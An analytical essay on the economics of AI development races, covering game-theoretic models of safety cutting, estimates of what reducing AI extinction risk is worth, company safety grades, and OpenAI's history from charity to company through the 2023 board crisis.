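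Askell and colleagues describe how this problem arises when a company underestimates the risk. That company sees less danger in cutting corners, so more careful companies expect it to do so and have less reason to hold back themselves. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. It also raises the possibility that government officials, like the worried firm in the example, would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was to fall behind a rival.

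People also disagree about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma argument that a country should race because its rival will race regardless. It argues that racing adds to several kinds of risk, that people may overestimate what the winner would gain, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If all this is right, racing is a mistake even for a selfish country. But a government will hold back only if it believes this and thinks its rival does too.

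### Cutting safety to win

Real developers can choose how much safety to give up, not just whether to race or hold back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

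A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as the disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ. Against this, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

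s = μ/(e × n),

or when s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know more. The table applies them with maximum enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2. At this value of μ, the most capable possible team's lead over the least capable is twice what any team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

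| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each team has a smaller chance of winning safely and so less to lose by taking risks. The danger also rises when the teams' capabilities are public, because the leading team then takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead, which is very little if a rival is close.

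Enmity matters more than either. If enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.5, the 60% chance of disaster in the top row falls to 20%. If e is 0, every team takes full precautions, however many teams there are. This is the shared-interest argument in its simplest form, and it requires that rivals not mind losing to each other. An American developer might accept losing to another American company but regard a Chinese victory as nearly as bad as a disaster.

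A promise to share the prize has much the same effect as lower enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a windfall clause, under which developers agree in advance to give away a large part of any enormous profit from AI. If e is 1 and everyone knows that the leader is ahead by 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 50%. If the winner must also donate half its prize to causes that firms value at 60% of a win of their own, enmity in effect falls to 0.625, and the leader raises its safety to 80%.

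Bova and colleagues found that firms gain most from joining such an agreement when the race is most dangerous, because they all benefit from the lower risk. In their design, the agreement takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so no firm has to give up its profits alone. They acknowledge that the winner of the race might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts and keep the money.

### When the shared loss cancels out

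The finance scholar David Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He models two players who are both close to deploying a powerful AI and asks when one of them will go first. Let V be the value of a working system, I the cost of deploying it and π the probability that it is safe. The second player gets a share S of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The player that goes first can expect

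(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the player that waits can expect

SπV − (1 − π)D.

A player goes first if the first amount is larger than the second. But the expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, so it doesn't affect the choice.

When V = 100, I = 10, π = 0.8, S = 0 and D = 400, the first player expects to lose 10 and the second expects to lose 80, so going first is better by 70. Doubling the loss from the disaster, D, raises the expected losses to 90 and 160, but going first is still better by 70.

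In this example, a player will deploy any system worth more than 12.5. But deployment has a positive expected value only if the system is worth more than 112.5, or 212.5 when D is 800. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because players in it rush to deploy a system that they expect to leave them worse off. A worse disaster widens the region but does not delay deployment. The probability of disaster does affect when players deploy, because a disaster also destroys the prize. If π fell to 0.4, they would wait until the system was worth 25.

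Rohin Shah drew hope from the difference between AI and nuclear weapons. Tan also contrasts the two but reaches the opposite conclusion. In a nuclear standoff, a country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so it becomes more cautious as the weapons become more destructive. In Tan's AI race, a player that waits suffers the disaster anyway.

He also doubts the common hope that a limited AI disaster would make developers more careful. Such a warning would raise everyone's estimate of D, but D has no effect on the choice. The warning would help only if it led governments to change what the players stand to gain or lose.

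The result gets worse if each player thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a company believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. Going first then lowers the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which is worth another 40 to the company when D is 400, and 80 when D is 800. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". Because it grows with D, the companies most afraid of a disaster may also be the most eager to deploy first. Two rivals can both reason this way, although at least one must be wrong about which is safer.

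One of Tan's two remedies is a penalty that only the first player pays. A developer would deposit money before deployment and lose the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The rival does not share this loss, so the loss does not cancel out. The penalty has to be 2D, or 800 in the example, to make the first player wait until deployment benefits the two players together, because each would lose D in a disaster. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but he argues that a smaller sum would still delay deployment and that the rule is more practical for disasters that society would survive.

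His other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, if the second player were guaranteed 47% of the value, neither player would deploy a system worth less than 212.5, which is also the value at which deployment begins to benefit the two players combined. With an even split, neither player would have a reason to go first.

The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that each player chooses only between deploying now and watching its rival deploy now. Waiting another year together is not an option, even though Tan assumes that a year of safety research would make the system safer. He defends this by arguing that the race is already under way, so each player should expect the other to press ahead. He contrasts his result with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and a severe enough disaster makes restraint stable.

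In the two-firm example, D mostly cancels out when the rival races, because the firm is choosing between a 20% and a 22% chance of disaster. If both figures were 20%, D would cancel out completely. When the rival is careful, the choice is between 2% and 20%, so D matters a great deal.

### When a pause buys safety

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study a race with no finishing line. Two firms can change speed whenever they like, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). Safety research advances at a steady speed g, which is slower than full speed. The danger depends on how far the most capable system has got ahead of safety research. If x is that distance, the hazard rate, or the chance of disaster per unit of time, is

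λ(x) = 0 when x is zero or less, and

λ(x) = λ₀ + φ(x) when x is greater than zero.

The danger can jump by λ₀ as soon as capability overtakes safety. The additional danger, φ(x), starts at zero and never falls as capability's lead x grows. Two firms face no risk if they advance together at speed g and stay level with safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

Both firms earn money throughout. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own system improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's improves, with α greater than β. A disaster ends the profits of both. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises the danger two firms would face if they raced from a position level with safety research. There are three cases:

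- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. The cutoff is the extra growth in profit that each firm gets when both race instead of pacing.
- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. This cutoff is the extra growth a firm gets by racing when its rival races anyway.

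In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, between the two cutoffs, so either outcome is possible. Two level firms each get 0.40 per unit of starting profit if they pace together and about 0.345 if they race. A leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does gets about 0.340, so it keeps racing. It would slow down if it expected the rival to do the same after catching up.

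A high danger therefore favours restraint, as the shared-interest argument predicts, but when the danger is low the firms may race indefinitely. Since the hazard never falls while they race, a disaster eventually happens. The firms accept this because they value early profits more than distant ones. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profit as the cost of disaster, and they note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would pace themselves more readily.

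Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, because a firm then gains less from racing than from pacing. If the hazard above the safety line were a constant 0.9, raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 would lower the cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5, and constant racing would stop being an equilibrium. But if capability is already far ahead of safety research, the leader does better to keep racing, because pausing would mean a long wait in which its existing systems remained dangerous and its profits stopped growing.

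Pacing is also harder when firms can hide their progress. Suppose each firm sees only the systems its rival has released, and firms release systems six months after building them. With g at 0.5, a firm that secretly works at full speed gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. If the danger is low, pacing is impossible even with a very short delay. If the danger is high enough, pacing can survive any delay. In between, pacing may last only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. These are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff.

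This seems to contradict Armstrong's team, who found that more knowledge leads to more danger. But the competitors in Armstrong's model choose a level of safety once and never see how the others respond. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep watching one another, so a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to do the same, and a firm that slows down can hope its rival will slow down too.

Even then, knowledge does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study a related model in which a firm that stops can never restart. Each firm suspects that its rival will never stop. If trust is low, both firms race until the disaster happens. If it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to the end. Faster detection can make matters worse when trust is moderate, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

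### Why the models disagree

Tan concludes that a worse disaster does not slow a race, while Fudenberg and Koh conclude that a greater danger can stop one. They disagree largely because they make different assumptions about what happens when one firm pauses. In Tan's model, its rival deploys instead, and the danger is the same as before. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most capable system creates danger, so when the leader pauses, the danger stops growing until its rival catches up.

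They also make different assumptions about the prize. Tan gives the winner nearly everything, permanently. Fudenberg and Koh let the firm in second place keep earning money, so a leader can let its rival catch up without losing everything. In the two-firm example, suppose D stays at 40, but a lone racer takes 60 of the prize and leaves 40 for the firm that held back. Racing alone is then worth 40, less than the 48.2 from mutual restraint. If the rival races, holding back is worth 24 and racing is worth 30.2. This change in the prize turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, even though the danger is no greater.

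Askell and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the winner will take everything. Late entrants can learn from the leader's research and often outperform the leader, and AI development may be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no final victory. So far, several developers have sold competing systems at the same time, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. That could change if one company's AI became able to improve itself too fast for rivals to keep up.

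Tan's assumption about pausing looks more realistic when several developers are close together, since the others would overtake the leader within months if it stopped. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, takes a position between the two, assuming that each of N laboratories contributes 1/N of the danger. If there are three, a laboratory that holds back can directly remove at most a third of the danger, though its rivals may change their own speed in response.

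Gan applies the model to the period in which AI goes from automating the work of machine-learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. Three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same pace for all three to maximise their combined payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. If the laboratories still chose their own pace but speed no longer improved their chances of winning the prize, they would take 55 months, with a 12% chance of catastrophe. Removing the advantage of speed therefore removes almost all the extra danger from racing, even though each laboratory still ignores the harm it does to the others.

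These figures describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose a strength for the contest that would make racing laboratories go at an assumed speed. The conclusion that the contest causes most of the danger depends partly on that choice and partly on the order of the calculation. The contest accounts for 91% of the extra danger if one removes it first, but 39% if one first makes each laboratory count all the harm from its own research.

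The number of competitors has a large effect, as Armstrong's team also found. Under Gan's settings, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four.

### The same problem with a hundred polluters

A climate game has many more players, and each has less influence. Suppose that each of 100 equal countries can spend 10 to cut its emissions, and that each country's cut saves every country 0.5 in damage. A country that spends 10 gains 50 if all the others do the same, but only 0.5 if it acts alone.

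A tenfold increase in D turned the AI race into an assurance game, but if the damage from emissions is ten times as great, a country that cuts its own still spends 10 to gain 5, so it is better off doing nothing. Other countries' behaviour doesn't change this, because each cut saves the same amount whether or not anyone else makes one. In an AI race, a rival's restraint can make a firm's own restraint worthwhile, whereas learning that its neighbours are cutting emissions gives a country no such reason to cut its own. The ozone treaty's trade ban gave countries a reason to join once others had.

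The contrast is weaker for the largest economies. If Bilal and Känzig are right, the United States bears about a sixth of the damage its own emissions cause, so its position is more like that of one of several AI laboratories than that of a small country like Denmark.

AI developers also have an incentive to be first, whereas a country gets no reward for burning its coal before its neighbours do. Gan calculates that a racing laboratory would accept a month's delay only if it reduced the total hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. Of those points, 0.25 come from ordinary impatience for profit, 0.5 from harm to the other laboratories, and 7.5 from the contest to be first.

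## What safety is worth to the living, and what is spent on it

In the race models, the modeller chooses the size of the loss from a disaster. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has tried to estimate that loss, and to work out how much a society should spend on protection from AI if it cares only about people who are already alive.

### The price of a 1% risk

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, a person would pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of death. That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, compares the danger from AI with Covid-19, which had a death rate of roughly 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit the pandemic.

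The right amount to spend also depends on how much safety the money buys. Jones supposes that N people each spend x, and writes the chance of extinction as

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α is how effective the spending is. Jones sets α by choosing ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. With his baseline values, spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, spending a second year's lowers it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending can lower it below 0.5%.

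| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Part of that share removed by a year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

Using baseline values, Jones finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. In ten million simulations with values drawn from the ranges in the table, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%, where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. These figures give no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation as large as today's population raises the baseline amount to 29.5%.

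One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount to spend on safety was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

The baseline result looks too high given the $10 million value Jones places on a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model measures spending in units of ten years' income but the value of a life in units of one year's income. With both in the same units, safety is worth a tenth as much relative to its cost. Even the first dollar spent then buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so a society facing a 1% risk should spend nothing, as should most of the simulated societies.

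A larger risk would still justify heavy spending. With the units matched and the other baseline values unchanged, spending at least 1% of GDP is worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.6%. The best amount is 8.3% of GDP for a 5% risk and 15.8% for a 10% risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. A little altruism also justifies more spending. If people facing a 1% risk also counted one future generation, they should spend just under 3% of GDP.

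Shulman and Thornley reach the same broad conclusion by a different route in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, without any appeal to the distant future.

### What one person would pay

Jones calls his calculation selfish, but it measures the self-interest of society as a whole. If the risk is 10% and every American contributes a dollar, each gets about four dollars' worth of safety. But safety is a public good, so a person who contributes a dollar when no one else does gets back about a hundred-millionth of a dollar and has no selfish reason to donate.

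Even the people who run AI companies, who are rich and can affect the risk directly, could have a selfish reason to refuse a precaution. Suppose a founder values their own life at $10 billion, a thousand times the official figure, and owns a $20 billion stake in the company. A precaution that removes a 1% risk of death is worth $100 million to the founder. If it also lowers the company's value by 1%, it costs the founder $200 million. A selfish founder would refuse it, although it would be worth $34 trillion to Americans as a whole.

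Founders, however, rarely pay the whole cost of a precaution. If a founder owns a tenth of the company and it spends $500 million on safety, the founder loses $50 million and gains safety worth $100 million to them. Someone who controls a company but owns only a small part of it therefore has more reason to spend its money on safety than a sole owner does. But if two rivals create most of the danger and the company can remove only a third of it, the founder's gain falls to $33 million, which is less than the loss.

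Jones similarly writes that what AI laboratories do has "huge externalities," and he suggests taxing the chips they use and spending the revenue on safety research.

### When living people would take the gamble

Self-interest can also favour taking the risk. People alive today might accept a considerable chance of extinction in exchange for AI that made them much richer or cured most diseases. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates how large a chance they would accept.

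In one version, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone when people first use it. The highest risk of extinction that a society should accept, shown in the table, depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number, γ. When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount of satisfaction. When γ is 2 or 3, satisfaction approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

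| How fast consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ close to 1) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who already live comfortably gain little from more possessions. Longer life can justify a larger risk, because extra years do not lose their value the way extra possessions do. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

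The answer can also depend heavily on small changes in the danger. In another version, using AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. With γ at 1, society should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer with a one in three chance of extinction along the way. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never start using AI.

Jones's model implies that rich people should be less willing to gamble than poor people, since they already have most of what money can buy. By that reasoning, founders of AI companies should be among the most careful people. But in slides from August 2025, Jones asked whether entrepreneurs might simply not be very risk averse. Founders may also want to win or to have a place in history, and those goals don't have to lose their appeal as founders get richer.

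The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a stronger case for accepting risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers AI that far surpasses humans and asks when people now alive should want somebody to launch it. He compares the choice to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would mean living about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

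(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

But people need not choose between launching now and never launching. They could wait while researchers make the system safer. Suppose the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, and write m₀ and m₁ for the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. In Bostrom's simplest model, the best time to wait is

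t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, people should wait about two and a half years and launch when it reaches 3.4%. If it falls by a tenth each year, they should wait eight months and accept a risk of 18.6%. If it falls by only a twentieth each year, they should launch at once and accept the full 20%. Waiting a year exposes the average person to a 2.5% chance of dying from something else, so slow safety research is not worth waiting for.

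In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is often to develop AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, when researchers can study the finished system. He does not treat the results as policy advice, and he lists many ways a badly run pause could backfire. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

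The 97% figure depends on superintelligence defeating ageing and on ordinary people receiving the treatment, which are both large assumptions. Bostrom also shows that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch, while people who are healthy and comfortable should usually prefer to wait. Most leaders of AI companies are in the second group, but Bostrom notes that people who take part in a successful launch might gain "disproportionate profits and glory".

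Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. He therefore thought that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger. A company that would not launch a system with a 30% chance of disaster might launch one with a 10% chance, exposing the public to a risk it would otherwise have avoided.

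Bostrom's calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. Extinction would deprive them of their whole lives, and they can neither refuse the gamble nor pay anyone to avoid it. Their loss is an externality, like the damage today's emissions do to later generations. In 2003, Bostrom argued that if future people count too, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction.

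Concern for the future does not always lead to caution, though. In Jones's 2023 model with unlimited consumption and γ at 2, giving more weight to the future lowers the risk a society accepts from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same society accepts a 91% risk, because all later generations would live longer too.

### What is being spent

Frontier developers publish little about how much of their money, staff or computing power goes to safety. OpenAI's 2023 promise to give a safety team 20% of its computing power was unusual because it named a figure. A full account would be hard to draw up anyway, because some work has more than one purpose. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer but also easier to sell, and companies could reasonably disagree about which budget should pay for it.

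The largest recent pledge comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit part of OpenAI. According to the company's survey response in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the foundation has committed $25 billion to curing disease and "AI resilience". The AI resilience work includes independent testing of AI, industry standards and basic safety research. In March 2026 the foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of the total within a year. The founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away most of their wealth, which could eventually pay for a great deal of safety research.

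Governments and other donors have provided smaller sums. Britain put an initial £100 million into the 2023 taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Early in 2025 the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, distributed more than $30 million that year, mostly for work on AI. By comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together made capital investments of more than $350 billion in 2025, largely in data centres.

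*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), puts the shortfall in its title at more than three orders of magnitude, or over a thousandfold. Against Jones's $310 billion, that would mean spending of less than $310 million a year. The OpenAI Foundation could pass that alone if it spent a third of its first $1 billion on safety. But even $3 billion a year in total safety spending would be only about a hundredth of what Jones recommends.

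Free-riding would produce a gap like this, but so could other causes. A company that puts the risk at 1% might spend little because it thinks little is needed. With the units matched, Jones's formula would support that decision even for society as a whole. There may also be too few researchers or promising ideas to absorb much more money. An OpenAI programme that offered $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health received more than 1,000 applications, which is weak evidence against such a shortage, though many of the applications may have been poor.

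Safety spending is also an incomplete measure of effort. A company that holds back a product for a month of testing may lose more than its safety team costs in a year, but that loss doesn't appear in any safety budget. And a large safety budget does little good if managers can ignore what the team finds. The gap between what safety is worth and what is spent on it is therefore better evidence that society underinvests in safety than that any particular company is careless, and it suggests underinvestment only if the risk is at least a few percent.

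### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on what they do rather than what they spend. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public documents and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score, where an A is worth 4.0.

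| Company | Overall grade | Score | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | C− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

All nine companies face the same threat of extinction, yet their grades range from C+ to F. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team and noted that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the most extreme risks. Even the leading companies have retreated from earlier promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to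 pause.

The grades have serious limits, several of which the Future of Life Institute acknowledges. Reviewers depend on what companies choose to reveal, so a secretive company can look careless. They also have to assume that official reports are true. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, and not every reviewer grades every area. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that a score does not certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

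Some of the indicators also reflect the institute's own views. A company can gain credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a statement the institute organised in 2025, which called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely. Work for the armed forces counts towards the grade for current harms, although people who want safe AI disagree about whether companies should do it. A company could reasonably reject the statement or accept a defence contract and still take great care to keep its systems under control.

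Existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, was every company's worst area or tied for worst. One might expect it to be their best if fear for their own lives were the main reason that companies invest in safety. The low scores may be partly because the task is harder. The reviewers grade against an absolute standard, and nobody yet knows how to control such a system reliably, whereas any company can publish a whistleblowing policy. But difficulty cannot explain why four of the nine companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, have not published a full safety framework.

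## OpenAI, from charity to company

OpenAI, which came second in the Future of Life Institute's index with a C, began in 2015 as a charity. Its founders included wealthy people who feared advanced AI and hoped to make it safer by building it themselves. If such people can steer the technology with their money, one would expect to see it at OpenAI.

### A charity to rival Google

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a British company trying to build AI as capable as people. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that nothing was likely to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI that December with the engineer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others. They made it a charity so its researchers would not have to earn money for shareholders.

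Backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI received less than $150 million in donations. Musk gave $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). By 2017 the founders thought they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing power. They began to discuss a for-profit company, then argued about who would control it. Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that his terms could give him absolute control over AGI, which was what they had all feared from Google.

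According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), Musk proposed in early 2018 that he either take a majority stake in a profit-making subsidiary or fold OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board. In 2023 he founded a rival, xAI, which has since received an F in the institute's index. The founders agreed that AI was dangerous, but neither side trusted the other to control it. This resembles David Tan's "saviour premium", in which people who think they are the most careful have an extra reason to build AI first.

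### A promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of development would become a race, with too little time for safety.

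In terms of Armstrong's model, a developer that kept this promise would feel no enmity towards a careful rival, so it would have no reason to cut safety to win. But OpenAI decides for itself which rivals share its values, and a company that wants to keep competing can always find fault with the others. The promise also suits a race with one clear leader better than one among several close competitors, since helping one of them would not stop the rest. In the same charter, OpenAI argued that it had to work at the cutting edge of AI because advocating safety would not be enough.

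OpenAI still had the charter on its website in June 2026. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published that April, set out five principles for the company but did not repeat the promise. Altman expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. This suits a race among several companies better than the promise did, but Altman did not say what would trigger such cooperation or offer to give up OpenAI's own project.

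### What a board seat cost

Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended granting OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee work on safety and governance. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage research on preventing misalignment. Open Philanthropy expected to achieve more through this partnership than through the money. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

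Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the money from Open Philanthropy's grant did not matter much to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, which he thought was an endorsement as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

People at the two organisations also had close personal ties, which Open Philanthropy disclosed. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties probably helped Karnofsky learn what was happening inside OpenAI, but they may also have made it harder for him to oppose people there.

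Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Boards meet in private, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether he changed any decision. But Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become extraordinarily important, and $30 million would not have bought a seat a few years later. Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021 and voted to dismiss Altman in 2023.

### A limit on profit

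OpenAI needed far more money than donors were giving, so in 2019 it created a profit-making subsidiary, controlled by the charity, that capped investors' returns. The move drew criticism at the time, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the charity. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023.

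OpenAI gave safety as one reason for the cap. It feared that without one, it would have an incentive to pursue ever larger profits and might release something catastrophically dangerous.

The cap changes an investor's incentives only when returns are close to the limit. Suppose an investor who put in $10 million can earn up to $1 billion. Once the stake is worth $1 billion, the investor gains nothing from a risky launch that might double the company's value, but if the stake is worth only $100 million, the investor gains as much from the launch as an ordinary shareholder would. The cap therefore did little to slow a company whose investors were still far from the limit.

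### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the charity's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Sutskever, Toner and two other directors voted to remove him. Formally, they had complete control. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and OpenAI had advised investors to view their investments as something like a donation.

But the board could not run OpenAI without its staff or Microsoft's computers. Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, and Sutskever signed it too. Investors pressed for Altman's return. Many employees had a lot of money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a company valuation of $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed without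 Altman. When executives warned that the company might not survive, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and Sutskever lost their seats on the board.

Employees may also have had motives other than money. The board had explained very little, many employees admired Altman, and colleagues urged one another to sign. It is also unclear whether the dispute was about safety. A law firm that investigated for the new board attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner, however, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures.

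The crisis is therefore weak evidence about how employees weigh safety against wealth, but much stronger evidence about who could overrule whom. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have built the same systems there without a charity to oversee them, so the board could not have made the world safer by holding out.

### A fifth of the computing power

Four months before the crisis, OpenAI had announced a superalignment team to look for ways to control AI much smarter than people. Sutskever led it with another researcher, Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years.

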